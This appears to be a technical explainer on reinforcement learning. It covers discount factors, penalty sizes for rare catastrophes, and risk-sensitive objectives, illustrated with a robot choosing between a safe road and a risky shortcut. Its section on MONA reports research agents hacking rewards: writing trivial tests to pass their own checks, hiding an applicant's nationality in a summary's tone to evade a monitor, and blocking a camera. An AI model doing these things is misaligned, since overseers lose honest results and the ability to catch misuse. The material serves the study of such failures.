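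At γ = 0.99, Zhou and colleagues' trained agents settled on a path of 28 steps. A route that climbs four rows before crossing has the same length, and four rows is just high enough to survive a single gust, so the result does not mean that a high γ made the agent reckless. The longer routes at lower discount factors would then mainly protect against several gusts in quick succession.

Negative rewards can also reverse the effect of γ. If the designer subtracts 2 from every reward in version A, a crash lets the robot avoid an endless series of negative rewards, and the threshold penalty becomes 1/((1 − γ)γ^10). This threshold falls from 2,048 at γ = 0.5 to a minimum of about 28.5 at γ = 0.91, then rises to 111 at γ = 0.99. In many tasks, the agent receives a small negative reward at each step so that it hurries. A designer who raises γ in such a task may have to raise the penalty too.

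### The costs of a long horizon

A discount factor close to 1 also makes learning harder. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes γ's role in defining the agent's objective from its role in controlling how strongly errors in the estimated value of the next state carry over into the estimate for the current one. A designer who cares about the undiscounted total reward may therefore train with a lower γ, accepting some bias in exchange for less noise.

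In the simple case where rewards vary independently, each with standard deviation σ, the noise in the return has standard deviation σ/√(1 − γ²), which is 2.3σ at γ = 0.9 and 7.1σ at γ = 0.99.

Errors in a model of the environment distort value estimates more when the discount factor is higher. Suppose the robot's model wrongly gives the safe road a 1% chance of ending at each step. At γ = 0.9, the road's estimated value falls from 10 to 9.2. At γ = 0.99, it falls from 100 to 50. The robot would still avoid the shortcut, which is worth only 19 at γ = 0.99, but an error of that size could easily change its choice between two safe roads.

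*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that an agent planning with an inaccurate model can do better with a shorter horizon than the one its designer cares about. A shorter horizon reduces the number of policies that could be optimal, which limits how much the agent can overfit to accidental features of its data.

Later researchers describe discounting as a form of regularisation, the general name for techniques that limit overfitting by keeping estimates simple. The algebra shows why. If the designer wants a discount factor γ_e but trains with a lower γ, the learner's target is

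R + γV(s′) = R + γ_e V(s′) − (γ_e − γ)V(s′)

The last term pulls the estimated future towards zero. According to Wang and colleagues' review, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) proved in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that for several standard algorithms, lowering γ has the same effect as adding an explicit regularisation term. The review also reports that Rathnam and colleagues found in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (2024) that lowering γ everywhere can amount to making uneven and undesirable prior assumptions about how the environment behaves.

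For a designer worried about catastrophes, the more direct drawback of this regularisation is that it also shrinks delayed penalties. Version A needs no penalty when γ is 0.99, but lowering γ to 0.9 to stabilise training would raise the required penalty to 8.7. A designer who changes γ for stability therefore also needs to recalculate the penalty.

Wang and colleagues' experiments show that the best setting depends on the algorithm. They trained simulated robots with several fixed discount factors, using five runs for each. These are the average scores for a four-legged "ant":

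| Algorithm | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1,223 | 3,237 | 3,761 | 3,101 | 918 |
| PPO | 750 | 823 | 995 | 990 | 1,034 |

SAC did worse with an effective horizon of 1,000 steps than with one of 10. PPO did best with the longest horizon, although its scores were much lower at most settings. The runs varied widely, so the exact horizon at which SAC did best is uncertain.

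The evidence that a high γ slows learning is mixed. In theory, each round of Bellman updates may shrink the largest error only to γ times its previous size, so reducing it a hundredfold can take 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 458 at γ = 0.99. But when Zhou and colleagues trained agents on their windy grid with ten discount factors from 0.3 to 0.99, the learning speed hardly changed. They measured how long an agent took to find a route close to the optimal length, which can happen long before its value estimates are accurate. Their agents also stored a separate value for every state, so the result may not carry over to neural networks.

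### Shortening the horizon on purpose

A long horizon helps only if the reward function includes the harm. If the designer has not foreseen the harm or cannot detect it, looking further ahead may just help the agent find a harmful plan that earns a high reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a training method that shortens the horizon. The method targets "multi-step reward hacking", in which the agent earns a high return from an undesired strategy that requires several steps.

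MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It sets γ to 0, so training reinforces an action only for the reward given at that step. That reward is the sum of two parts:

r_MONA(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first part is the ordinary reward for the step. The second is an approval score, which is an overseer's rating of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must not base the score on what happens after the action. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, as long as the overseer can recognize how the preparation helps.

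Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

In version A, a robot with γ = 0 and no approval score would always take the shortcut, because the shortcut's immediate reward is 2, the safe road's is 1, and a penalty ten steps away has no effect on its choice. To keep the robot on the safe road, the overseer must rate the shortcut more than 1 point lower than the safe road. An overseer who knows about the crash can easily do this, but one who doesn't will let the robot crash, even if the designer has set a huge penalty.

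The researchers tested MONA in three environments that they built to make reward hacking likely:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of proper tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward and wrote better code.
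- **Loan decisions.** A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded decision. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, and a monitor that penalised any mention of it did not catch this. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.
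- **A camera and a hole.** An agent on a grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and push in a second box. With a horizon of one step and good approval scores, it pushed in one box as intended.

In the first two environments, both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from the horizon. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still didn't mention it, probably because it already tended not to before training.

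*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined data that the original researchers had released from a neural-network version of the camera task. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. This analysis confirms the original finding but is not an independent replication, because it uses the same data.

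Heath's own experiments replaced the perfect approval scores with scores from a trained classifier, which is closer to what a real project would have. The best of these agents never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agents may not have had time to learn. An agent that rarely completes its task has few chances to hack the reward, which makes the absence of hacking less informative.

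MONA's safety depends heavily on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model finish each episode and used the result as the approval score. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and it went back to covertly using nationality. If an overseer bases approval on the full real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

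MONA can also reduce performance. With perfect approval scores, it finds the optimal policy, and with scores based on an expert's policy, it does at least as well as the expert. But it is unlikely to learn a good strategy that the overseer cannot recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 Go match. Top players first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. MONA also does nothing to prevent harmful single actions, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct.

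Designers can also choose a horizon between the two extremes by counting rewards in full for M steps and ignoring all later ones. A longer horizon usually brings better performance and more reward hacking, but neither is guaranteed. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem where the intermediate horizon is the dangerous one, as in the hazard fork. An agent that optimises one step ahead earns 91, the best possible result, while one that optimises two steps ahead earns −91.

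Whether to lengthen or shorten the horizon therefore depends on what the designer knows about the harm. If the harm is known and training reliably penalises it, as with a robot that falls over, the horizon should be long enough for the penalty to affect the agent's choices. A short horizon makes more sense if the agent could earn reward through plans that nobody can evaluate, provided that an overseer can judge individual steps. Shortening the horizon without adding approval scores removes the deterrent without replacing it.

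### Discount factors that vary by state

A single γ has to suit every state, and some researchers let it vary instead. In Wang and colleagues' method, AdaGamma, a small neural network sets the discount factor for each state, within a range such as 0.9 to 0.999. A penalty k steps away is then multiplied by the discount factors of all the states along the way:

γ(s₀) × γ(s₁) × … × γ(s_{k−1}) × P

This network is difficult to train by reducing the error in the Bellman equation, because it can reduce the error by lowering γ, which makes the target depend less on uncertain future values. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the network gave almost every state the same discount factor, about 0.91. AdaGamma instead adjusts γ(s) until the one-step estimate R + γ(s)V(s′) matches a return calculated over five steps with a separate reference discount factor.

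They tested the method on a simulated navigation task that records safety violations as a cost, separately from the reward. The aim was to keep the cost below 25. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs with SAC:

| Discounting | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed γ = 0.99 | 27.82 ± 0.91 | 52.53 ± 40.75 |
| Lower γ where two value estimates disagree | 27.47 ± 1.24 | 37.46 ± 32.93 |
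| AdaGamma, five-step returns | 28.25 ± 1.05 | 29.37 ± 18.59 |
| AdaGamma, ten-step returns | 27.75 ± 0.85 | 56.20 ± 36.93 |
| AdaGamma, twenty-step returns | 27.71 ± 1.05 | 57.70 ± 48.42 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a better trade-off between reward and cost, although with five-step returns both improved. The evidence for the safety gain is weak. Results vary greatly between runs, the average cost is still above the limit, and the gain disappears with ten-step or twenty-step returns. With PPO, the cost fell by less, from 51.26 to 41.82.

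In the same experiments, SAC's average cost stayed between 46 and 54 across eight fixed discount factors from 0.9 to 0.999. If the agent had been ignoring distant harms, a horizon a hundred times longer should have made more difference, which suggests that delay was not the main source of violations in this task. The training setup also included a separate mechanism for enforcing the cost limit, so the results do not isolate the effect of γ on a penalty within the reward.

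Samiei and colleagues built an agent that learns separate action values for several discount factors, and a small network sets how much weight each set of values gets in each state. The agent adapted well when the researchers switched it between three tasks. But in about half of the runs, the network put most of the weight in the last task on discount factors that had done worse on their own.

A learned discount factor makes the penalty harder to set, because the formulas for the threshold assume a single known γ. With AdaGamma's range of 0.9 to 0.999, the discounted penalty at the fork in version A could be from 35% to 99% of its full value, and this share could change during training. A designer can monitor the share by multiplying the learned discount factors along recorded paths that ended in a crash.

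## Penalties for catastrophes that happen only sometimes

In version B of the running example, each step on the shortcut causes a crash with a small probability q. The shortcut gives a reward of a per step, and the safe road gives b. The robot can turn back after any step it survives, so it faces the same choice every time. We therefore only need to check whether taking one step on the shortcut and then returning to the safe road for good is better than staying on the safe road.

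The safe road is worth b/(1−γ). One step on the shortcut, followed by the safe road, is worth

Q(shortcut) = a + γ[(1 − q) × b/(1 − γ) − qP]

Since b/(1−γ) is the same as b + γb/(1−γ), the safe road is better when

a − b < γq × [P + b/(1 − γ)]

The left side is the extra reward for one step of danger. The right side is the loss from a crash, multiplied by its probability and discounted by one step. That loss includes the penalty and all the rewards the robot would have gone on to earn. Solving for P gives the threshold:

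P > (a − b)/(γq) − b/(1 − γ)

With a = 2, b = 1 and q = 0.001, the threshold at γ = 0.9 is about 1,101. In Version A, the threshold was only 8.7 at the same discount factor because the crash was certain. A crash that happens once in a thousand steps contributes a thousandth of its penalty to the value of each step.

Raising γ does little to restore the penalty's weight, because the crash's probability, rather than its delay, reduces that weight. A higher γ can still deter the robot by increasing the future rewards it would lose in a crash. The threshold is about 910 at γ = 0.99 but only 1 at γ = 0.999, where a robot that crashes loses future rewards worth 1,000.

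### When a crash only resets the robot

That last figure depends on the crash ending the robot's stream of rewards. In many training environments it doesn't. In the windy grid of Zhou and colleagues, for example, an agent that fell off the cliff went back to the start and carried on. If a crash merely returns the robot to the same road, the robot loses P and nothing else, so the second term of the formula vanishes:

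P > (a − b)/(γq)

| γ | Threshold if a crash ends the episode | Threshold if a crash resets the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,101 | 1,111 |
| 0.99 | 910 | 1,010 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 1,001 |

At γ = 0.999, the reset raises the threshold a thousandfold, even though the rewards, the discount factor and the danger don't change. If a penalty of 10 kept the robot off the shortcut, a designer who then added an automatic reset to speed up training could end up with a robot that always takes the shortcut. Training code that records a crash as a truncation has the same effect, because the learner then counts the rewards that would have followed.

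A reset that takes time falls between the two cases. If the robot earns nothing for k steps while someone repairs it, the second term becomes b(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). For a 100-step repair at γ = 0.999, this term is about 95 and the threshold is about 906.

### A penalty that works for any task reward

The formula for version B requires the designer to know each road's reward and how dangerous the road is. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) looks for a penalty that depends only on the environment and the range of possible task rewards. It studies undiscounted tasks that end in either a goal or an unsafe state. Often no policy can rule out an unsafe ending in such a task, so the paper calls a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of one from every state. The "Minmax penalty" is the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy safe in this sense for any task rewards in that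 range.

It depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of the task, from any starting state and under any policy that is sure to finish. The controllability C measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. To find it, one takes two policies, finds the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and records that difference. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. Written as a positive number, their penalty is

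P = (r_max − r_min) × D/C

or the size of the lowest ordinary reward, if that is larger. It replaces the usual reward for the step into the unsafe state.

The reasoning is similar to that for version B. A riskier policy can earn at most (r_max − r_min) × D more than the safest one before the task ends. Its probability of ending unsafely is also higher by at least C, so it loses at least C × P more to the penalty on average. The penalty is large enough once C × P exceeds (r_max − r_min) × D. In version B with a reset, the extra reward was a − b and the extra crash probability was q.

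Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a "chain walk". The goal is two moves from the start, with a midpoint in between, and the unsafe state is one move away in the other direction. One action heads for the midpoint and the other for the unsafe state, but each lands in the other's target with probability p. From the midpoint, each attempt to reach the goal succeeds with probability 1 − p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Every step gives a reward of −1. With p = 0 and no special penalty, the agent does best by ending in the unsafe state, because that takes one step and the goal takes two. The penalty must exceed 2 for the goal to become the better choice, and the formula gives exactly 2.

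Once there is some randomness, the formula gives more than the task needs. The chain walk is small enough to solve exactly:

| Slip probability p | Controllability C | Penalty from the formula | Enough for any task rewards from −1 to 0 | Enough for the actual rewards of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.24 | 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.33 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 20 | 7.3 | 2.82 |

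The formula's value grows without limit as p approaches 0.5, where the two actions become equally dangerous. With the actual rewards, the threshold approaches only 3, because near p = 0.5 the more dangerous action barely raises the chance of an unsafe ending and barely shortens the journey. The larger penalties are for tasks that reward the agent directly for choosing the more dangerous action.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tried leaving out either the diameter D or the controllability C, and suggest that C may be the more important of the two. Leaving out C can make the penalty too small. In the chain walk at p = 0.9, D alone gives a penalty of 10, which is less than the 11 required, while the full formula gives 12.5.

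As defined, C is 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe from every state, which makes the formula divide by zero. This happens even in the chain walk, because the agent's choice at the midpoint makes no difference. The paper avoids this by counting only the "relevant" policies. A designer using the formula should set C to the smallest nonzero difference.

A more serious problem is that the second part of the theorem is false. The first part, that any penalty above the formula's value makes the optimal policy safe for all task rewards, is consistent with the chain walk. The second part is that with any penalty below that value, the optimal policy is unsafe for all task rewards. A task with one decision is a counterexample. Suppose one action ends the task at the goal, the other ends it in the unsafe state, and task rewards lie between −1 and 0. Then D = C = 1, and the formula gives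 a penalty of 1. But with a penalty of 0.5 and a reward of 0 for reaching the goal, the agent still chooses the goal.

The claim makes more sense if it means that a smaller penalty no longer guarantees safety for *every* task reward. In the same example, the agent would prefer the unsafe state at −0.5 if the reward for reaching the goal were −1. But even this weaker claim is false in the chain walk at p = 0.25, where a penalty of 3, less than the formula's 4, is safe for every task reward in the range.

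A later poster summarizing the work, also titled *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), avoids the problem by stating only that the Minmax penalty lies between two bounds based on diameter and controllability. It also states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large task.

All these results concern unpredictable environments. An agent that acts partly at random also crashes only sometimes, even in a deterministic environment. Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty makes such an agent's unsafe actions rare and brings its choices among safe actions as close as desired to those of an agent that cannot take unsafe ones.

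### Estimating the penalty during training

Computing D and C exactly means evaluating every policy, which is impractical in all but tiny tasks. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore estimate the penalty from quantities that most learning algorithms already produce. The agent keeps track of the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it receives the difference between them as a penalty:

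P = V_max − V_min

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues), the 2026 version of the work, presents this rule as its main contribution. The rule works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

The rule leaves out the division by C. The researchers argue that accidents make up for this in an unpredictable environment, because each one lowers the agent's value estimates and so raises the penalty. Simple algebra shows how far this goes. Suppose the agent crashes with probability c from its worst state and otherwise earns m on average from there. Then V_min = m − cP, and the penalty settles at

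P = (V_max − m)/(1 − c)

The penalty doubles if half of the attempts from the worst state end in a crash, and grows very large if nearly all of them do. But a small risk spread over many steps hardly raises it. In version B at γ = 0.99, a robot that ignores the danger values the shortcut at about 182. No state is worth less than zero, so the rule sets the penalty at about 182, well below the threshold of 910. The theory does not cover version B, which has discounting and no goal, but many of the tasks engineers would apply such a rule to have the same features.

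The first experiments used a small grid with a goal, a wall and a patch of lava. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and a random action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. It learned by Q-learning, an algorithm that stores a value for each action in each state and moves it part of the way towards each new estimate. Small fixed penalties produced unsafe policies, while large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed reasonably well, and it grew when random actions were more frequent. The failure rate also grew, which was unavoidable because the agent started next to the lava.

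In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without touching several obstacles. A collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. The researchers added their estimated penalty to a standard algorithm, TRPO, and compared the result with plain TRPO and with TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two methods that limit a separate safety cost, here to zero. Over ten runs, the robot trained with the estimated penalty crashed far less than robots trained with the other three methods, which earned higher returns but kept crashing often.

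The comparison shows that a penalty of 1 was too small for this task and that the estimate did better. It is weaker evidence that the estimate was the right size, since a larger fixed penalty might have done as well. In a simpler task with one large obstacle, slipping more often had little effect on the robot's failure rate.

The method also treats all unsafe endings as equally bad, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest that future work scale the penalty by severity. Their goal is the lowest possible crash probability, so an agent that meets it would accept any loss of reward to remove even a tiny avoidable risk. A designer who does not want that has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for more reward.

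### The accident rate that a penalty implies

Any finite penalty makes that decision, whether or not the designer notices. In version B with a reset, the robot takes the shortcut whenever

q < (a − b)/(γP)

A penalty therefore implies a crash rate that the designer accepts. At γ = 0.99, with an extra reward of 1 per step for taking the shortcut, a penalty of 1,000 makes the robot accept up to one crash every 990 steps, or one every sixteen and a half minutes if each step takes a second. A penalty of a million lowers that limit to one crash every eleven and a half days. If the extra reward were ten times as large, the robot would accept ten times as many crashes under either penalty.

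A small change in the penalty can switch the agent abruptly from one behaviour to another. In version B, the robot always takes the shortcut when the penalty is below the threshold and never takes it when the penalty is above. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar jump in SafeLife, a set of grid tasks that measure an agent's side effects. In a task about removing patterns, the penalty hardly mattered below about 0.35. Above that, performance fell quickly. Side effects soon dropped to almost nothing, but only after performance had collapsed, so no intermediate penalty gave a good result on both. The change was more gradual in another task, which involved creating patterns.

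Self-driving cars are a natural place to ask what accident rate a penalty implies, because human drivers provide a comparison. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for published reward functions. They compared three drives:

- a successful trip to the destination
- a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway
- no trip at all, with the car left parked

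For each reward function, they looked for the probability of success w at which a gamble between the successful trip and the crash is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = w × G(success) + (1 − w) × G(crash)

They then converted this probability into a distance:

km per crash = [w/(1 − w) + 0.5] × length of the trip

The fraction w/(1 − w) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the half trip that ends in the crash.

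Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 if it succeeds and −400 if the car crashes, while staying parked earns 0. Driving breaks even with parking at a success probability of 0.8, or four successful trips for each crash. An agent maximizing this reward would therefore choose to drive even if it crashed only slightly less often than every 45 km. To raise this threshold to a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to set the reward for a crashed trip to about −10 million.

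Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and examined ten closely. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare the reward for a trip that ends in a crash with the reward for staying parked. In seven of those nine, the trip that ends in a crash earned more, so an agent maximising reward would choose to drive even if a crash was certain.

The other two set standards that were not much higher. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, and even the strictest allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as such a driver. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, which the researchers made by multiplying the age group's rate by 37, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, so real-world standards do not apply to it.

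These rates describe the reward functions, not how the trained cars drove. A capable agent may avoid crashing because a crash would lose it time or progress. The researchers also ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers trained with it, so the trained agents faced somewhat different trade-offs. Still, a reward function that ranks a guaranteed crash above staying parked gives an agent no reason to stop when it can't drive safely.

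One defence of such mild penalties is that a harsh one would teach an unskilled agent not to move at all. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Designers should base the true value on the acceptable accident rate, but in practice they seem to choose whatever makes training go smoothly. For eight of the publications, the authors described their design process, and all eight had adjusted the rewards by trial and error.

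Later work had not settled on a standard way to set these penalties. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes hand-set collision penalties for autonomous driving. Some researchers scale the penalty by the damage or the car's speed at impact, in effect accepting minor collisions more often than severe ones. According to the review, the main safety standards for road vehicles do not define safety in a form that a reward function could use.

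### Learning from crashes that rarely happen

A correctly sized penalty has no effect on a learner that has never experienced it. If the probability of a crash on each step of the shortcut is q = 0.001, a robot has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of taking 1,000 steps there without crashing, and so of seeing only the higher reward. It takes about 3,000 steps to have a 95% chance of at least one crash.

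It takes several crashes to estimate the risk well. Suppose the penalty is 2,000 and a crash resets the robot. Ignoring discounting, the shortcut then earns an average of 0 per step, and the safe road earns 1. But the penalty per step has a standard deviation of about 63, because it is nearly always 0 and occasionally 2,000. To reduce the standard error of the average to 0.5, half the difference between the roads, the robot needs about 16,000 steps, including about 16 crashes. With a penalty of 20,000, it would need about 4,400 steps by the same standard. No penalty, however large, brings the number below about 4,000, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty.

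Algorithms that give more weight to recent experience can also return to a dangerous action after a catastrophe, because later safe trials outweigh it. Suppose a Q-learning robot has γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, so each new result moves the stored value a tenth of the way. A crash ends the episode and carries a penalty of 2,000, well above the threshold of 1,101. Before its first crash, the robot values a step on the shortcut at 20 and a step on the safe road at 19, because the second value includes taking the shortcut from then on. The crash lowers the shortcut's value to about −162, so the robot switches to the safe road, whose value then settles at 10. Each time the robot tries the shortcut at random and survives, the shortcut's value moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 11. After about 50 such trials, the value is above 10 again and the robot returns to the shortcut.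 The chance of surviving all 50 is 95%. A penalty ten times as large would delay the return by only about 22 more trials.

To encourage exploration, some algorithms assume that untried actions are good, which draws the agent toward catastrophes it has not yet seen. In an early version of the experiments in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026), an optimistic planner steered toward the crash state because untried actions had low estimated costs and the crash state had no future costs. The researchers fixed this by giving every method the dead-end penalty in advance, so that none had to discover it.

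If the robot trains in a simulator, the designer can make crashes more common there. Suppose the true probability of a crash is 0.001 and the simulator raises it to 0.05. Without a correction, the robot learns to act as if crashes were fifty times as likely as they are. The learner can correct for this by multiplying the effect of each crash by 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 and the effect of each safe step by 0.999/0.95 ≈ 1.05, a technique called importance weighting. The average is then correct, and the robot needs only about 300 steps to reach the accuracy that took 16,000 before, because about 15 crashes occur in those 300 steps.

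This correction works only if the designer knows what causes crashes and roughly how often they happen. If the true probability is twice the assumed one, the corrected learner gives crashes half the weight they should have. A designer may prefer to skip the correction because exaggerating the danger pushes the agent towards caution, but this can hide differences between dangers. If two roads have true crash probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002 and the simulator sets both to 0.05, the robot cannot learn which is safer.

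Many algorithms store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. With these algorithms, the designer can also oversample crashes by replaying recorded ones more often than other steps. This stops the crashes' effect from fading as it did in the Q-learning example, but replaying a crash adds no new evidence about how common crashes are.

### Objectives that give more weight to bad outcomes

A rare crash may have little effect on the average return, so another common approach is to optimise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. An agent with a CVaR level of 10% chooses the policy with the highest average return over its worst 10% of episodes.

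Suppose the robot makes trips of 100 steps without discounting, and a crash ends the trip. At q = 0.001, about 9.5% of trips on the shortcut end in a crash. An agent that maximises its average return needs a penalty of about 950 to choose the safe road. An agent that maximises CVaR at the 10% level considers only the worst 10% of trips. On the shortcut, nearly all of these end in a crash, so a penalty of 4.4 is enough.

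The effect is much weaker when crashes are rarer than the chosen fraction. If q falls to 0.00001, only one trip in a thousand ends in a crash, so crashes make up a hundredth of the worst tenth. The agent then needs a penalty of about 9,900, compared with about 100,000 when it optimizes the average. A CVaR level of 10% can multiply the weight of a crash by at most ten. The designer still has to set a penalty that fits the danger, and must also choose the fraction.

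Other risk-sensitive methods change how much each return counts. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) cites Howard and Matheson (1972) for methods that do this with a nonlinear utility or an exponential transformation. For example, the agent might minimise the average of e^(−θG), where G is the return and θ sets the agent's aversion to risk. Large losses then count exponentially more than small ones.

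If a single step on the shortcut gains 1 and a crash resets the robot, an ordinary agent needs a penalty of 1,000 when q = 0.001 and a million when q is one in a million. With θ = 1, the required penalties fall to about 7.5 and 14.4, because they grow only with the logarithm of 1/q. However, they depend heavily on θ, and at θ = 0.1 the first rises to about 47. The exponential also makes learning less stable, because a single crash with a large penalty can outweigh everything else the agent has experienced.

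Neither method removes the sampling problem. If the robot has not crashed yet, its worst trips on the shortcut are still better than its trips on the safe road. CVaR can make this problem worse because it bases its estimate on only the worst tenth of trips.

### Risk-taking near a catastrophe boundary

An agent that maximises its plain average return can also behave cautiously near a catastrophe. Chen studied an agent whose state is a single number, such as the money it has left, with a catastrophe at zero. At each step it chooses between a guaranteed change and a gamble. The reward equals the change in the number, so the objective does not penalise risk itself.

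In one of Chen's examples, the safe action adds 1 to the agent's reserve. The gamble adds 24 with a probability of 0.65 and subtracts 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. The discount factor is 0.95 and the catastrophe has a value of −100. The optimal agent gambles when it has more than 30. At 30 or below, where one loss would mean catastrophe, it plays safe and rebuilds its reserve, so it never reaches zero. In a catastrophe, the agent would lose the rewards it could have earned later, as in the second term of the version B formula, and would also receive the penalty.

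Some of this caution remains even far from the boundary. Chen divides the value the agent loses when a gamble fails by the value it gains when one succeeds. In the example, this ratio settles at about 2.23 for large reserves. Only a small part of that is because the loss of 30 is larger than the gain of 24. Chen proves that in growing environments the ratio stays above 1 even if the loss and gain are the same size. The ratio depends on the odds, the relative sizes of the gain and the loss, and the discount factor, but not on the size of the penalty.

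The behaviour reverses when both actions make things worse on average. In another example, the safe action subtracts 16, while the gamble adds 30 with a probability of 0.4 and subtracts 50 otherwise. The gamble loses 18 on average, 2 more than the safe action, yet the optimal agent gambles whenever it is within 16 of zero. The safe action there causes the catastrophe immediately, while winning the gamble delays it, and discounting makes a later penalty smaller. In all 69 declining environments that Chen tested, the agent gambled in the states closest to catastrophe.

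No policy in this example could avoid the catastrophe, so the agent gambled to delay it. The penalty was already 100,000, and a larger one would only have made delay more valuable. A robot with a failing battery and no charger within reach is in a similar position. If its gambles also endanger people, the reward function needs a separate penalty for harming them, because the penalty for the robot's own failure encourages the gamble.

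Chen's results come mostly from exact calculations in a one-dimensional world. A Q-learning agent also learned values from experience, and these had correlations with the optimal values of 0.98 in growing environments and 1.00 in declining ones. However, the agent stored a separate value for every state, and even closely matching values can lead to the wrong choice in states where two actions are nearly equal in value.

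## How wide the margin must be for an agent that errs and explores

A penalty just above the threshold gives the safe action the higher true value, but an agent that makes errors and explores needs a wider margin. The width depends on how large its errors are and how it explores.

### Room for estimation errors

Suppose each estimated action value can be wrong by up to e. In the worst case, the agent underestimates the safe action by e and overestimates the catastrophic one by e, which shrinks the margin between them by 2e. The safe action is therefore guaranteed to rank higher only if the true margin exceeds 2e. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, proves this rule for any finite number of actions. The same proof shows that an agent misled by such errors loses at most 2e in value. That limit is little reassurance if the mistake is a crash, which the designer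 considers far worse than a small loss of return.

In version A at γ = 0.9, the margin is 0.349P − 3.03, so the penalty P must exceed about 8.7 + 5.7e for an error of e. An error of 1 raises the required penalty from 8.7 to 14.4. In version B, with a crash probability of 0.001 per step, the penalty must exceed 1,101 + 2,222e, or about 3,323 for an error of 1. The same error requires a much larger increase in the penalty in version B because the crash is so rare.

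The margin also shrinks when the agent acts more often, because each action then matters less. Suppose an engineer makes the version B robot decide ten times per second instead of once, and converts the rewards, the crash probability and γ to match. With a penalty of 3,323, the margin falls from 2 to about 0.23, even though the value of the safe road hardly changes.

Action gaps in trained networks can be very small. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from the Atari game Seaquest in which a network's average action value was 15 and its average action gap was 0.04. Errors of just over 0.02, about 0.13% of the average value, can then change the agent's choice. Many such changes are harmless in a game where single actions matter little, but one is enough to cause a crash if it happens at the last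 decision where the agent could still avoid an irrecoverable state.

Kolomeytsev also relates the harm from errors to how common small gaps are. If the share of states with a gap of u or less is at most C × u^k, errors of size e can make the agent choose the wrong action in at most C × (2e)^k of the states, and the average loss of value per decision is at most C × (2e)^(1+k). With k = 1, halving the errors halves the first limit but quarters the second. An agent's return can therefore improve faster than its rate of bad actions falls.

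More training does not always remove these errors. Kolomeytsev constructs a three-step task in which the learning process is perfect except that the agent's model of the rewards is wrong by a small amount η. The agent keeps making the wrong choice however long it trains, with a loss of nearly 2γη or more.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

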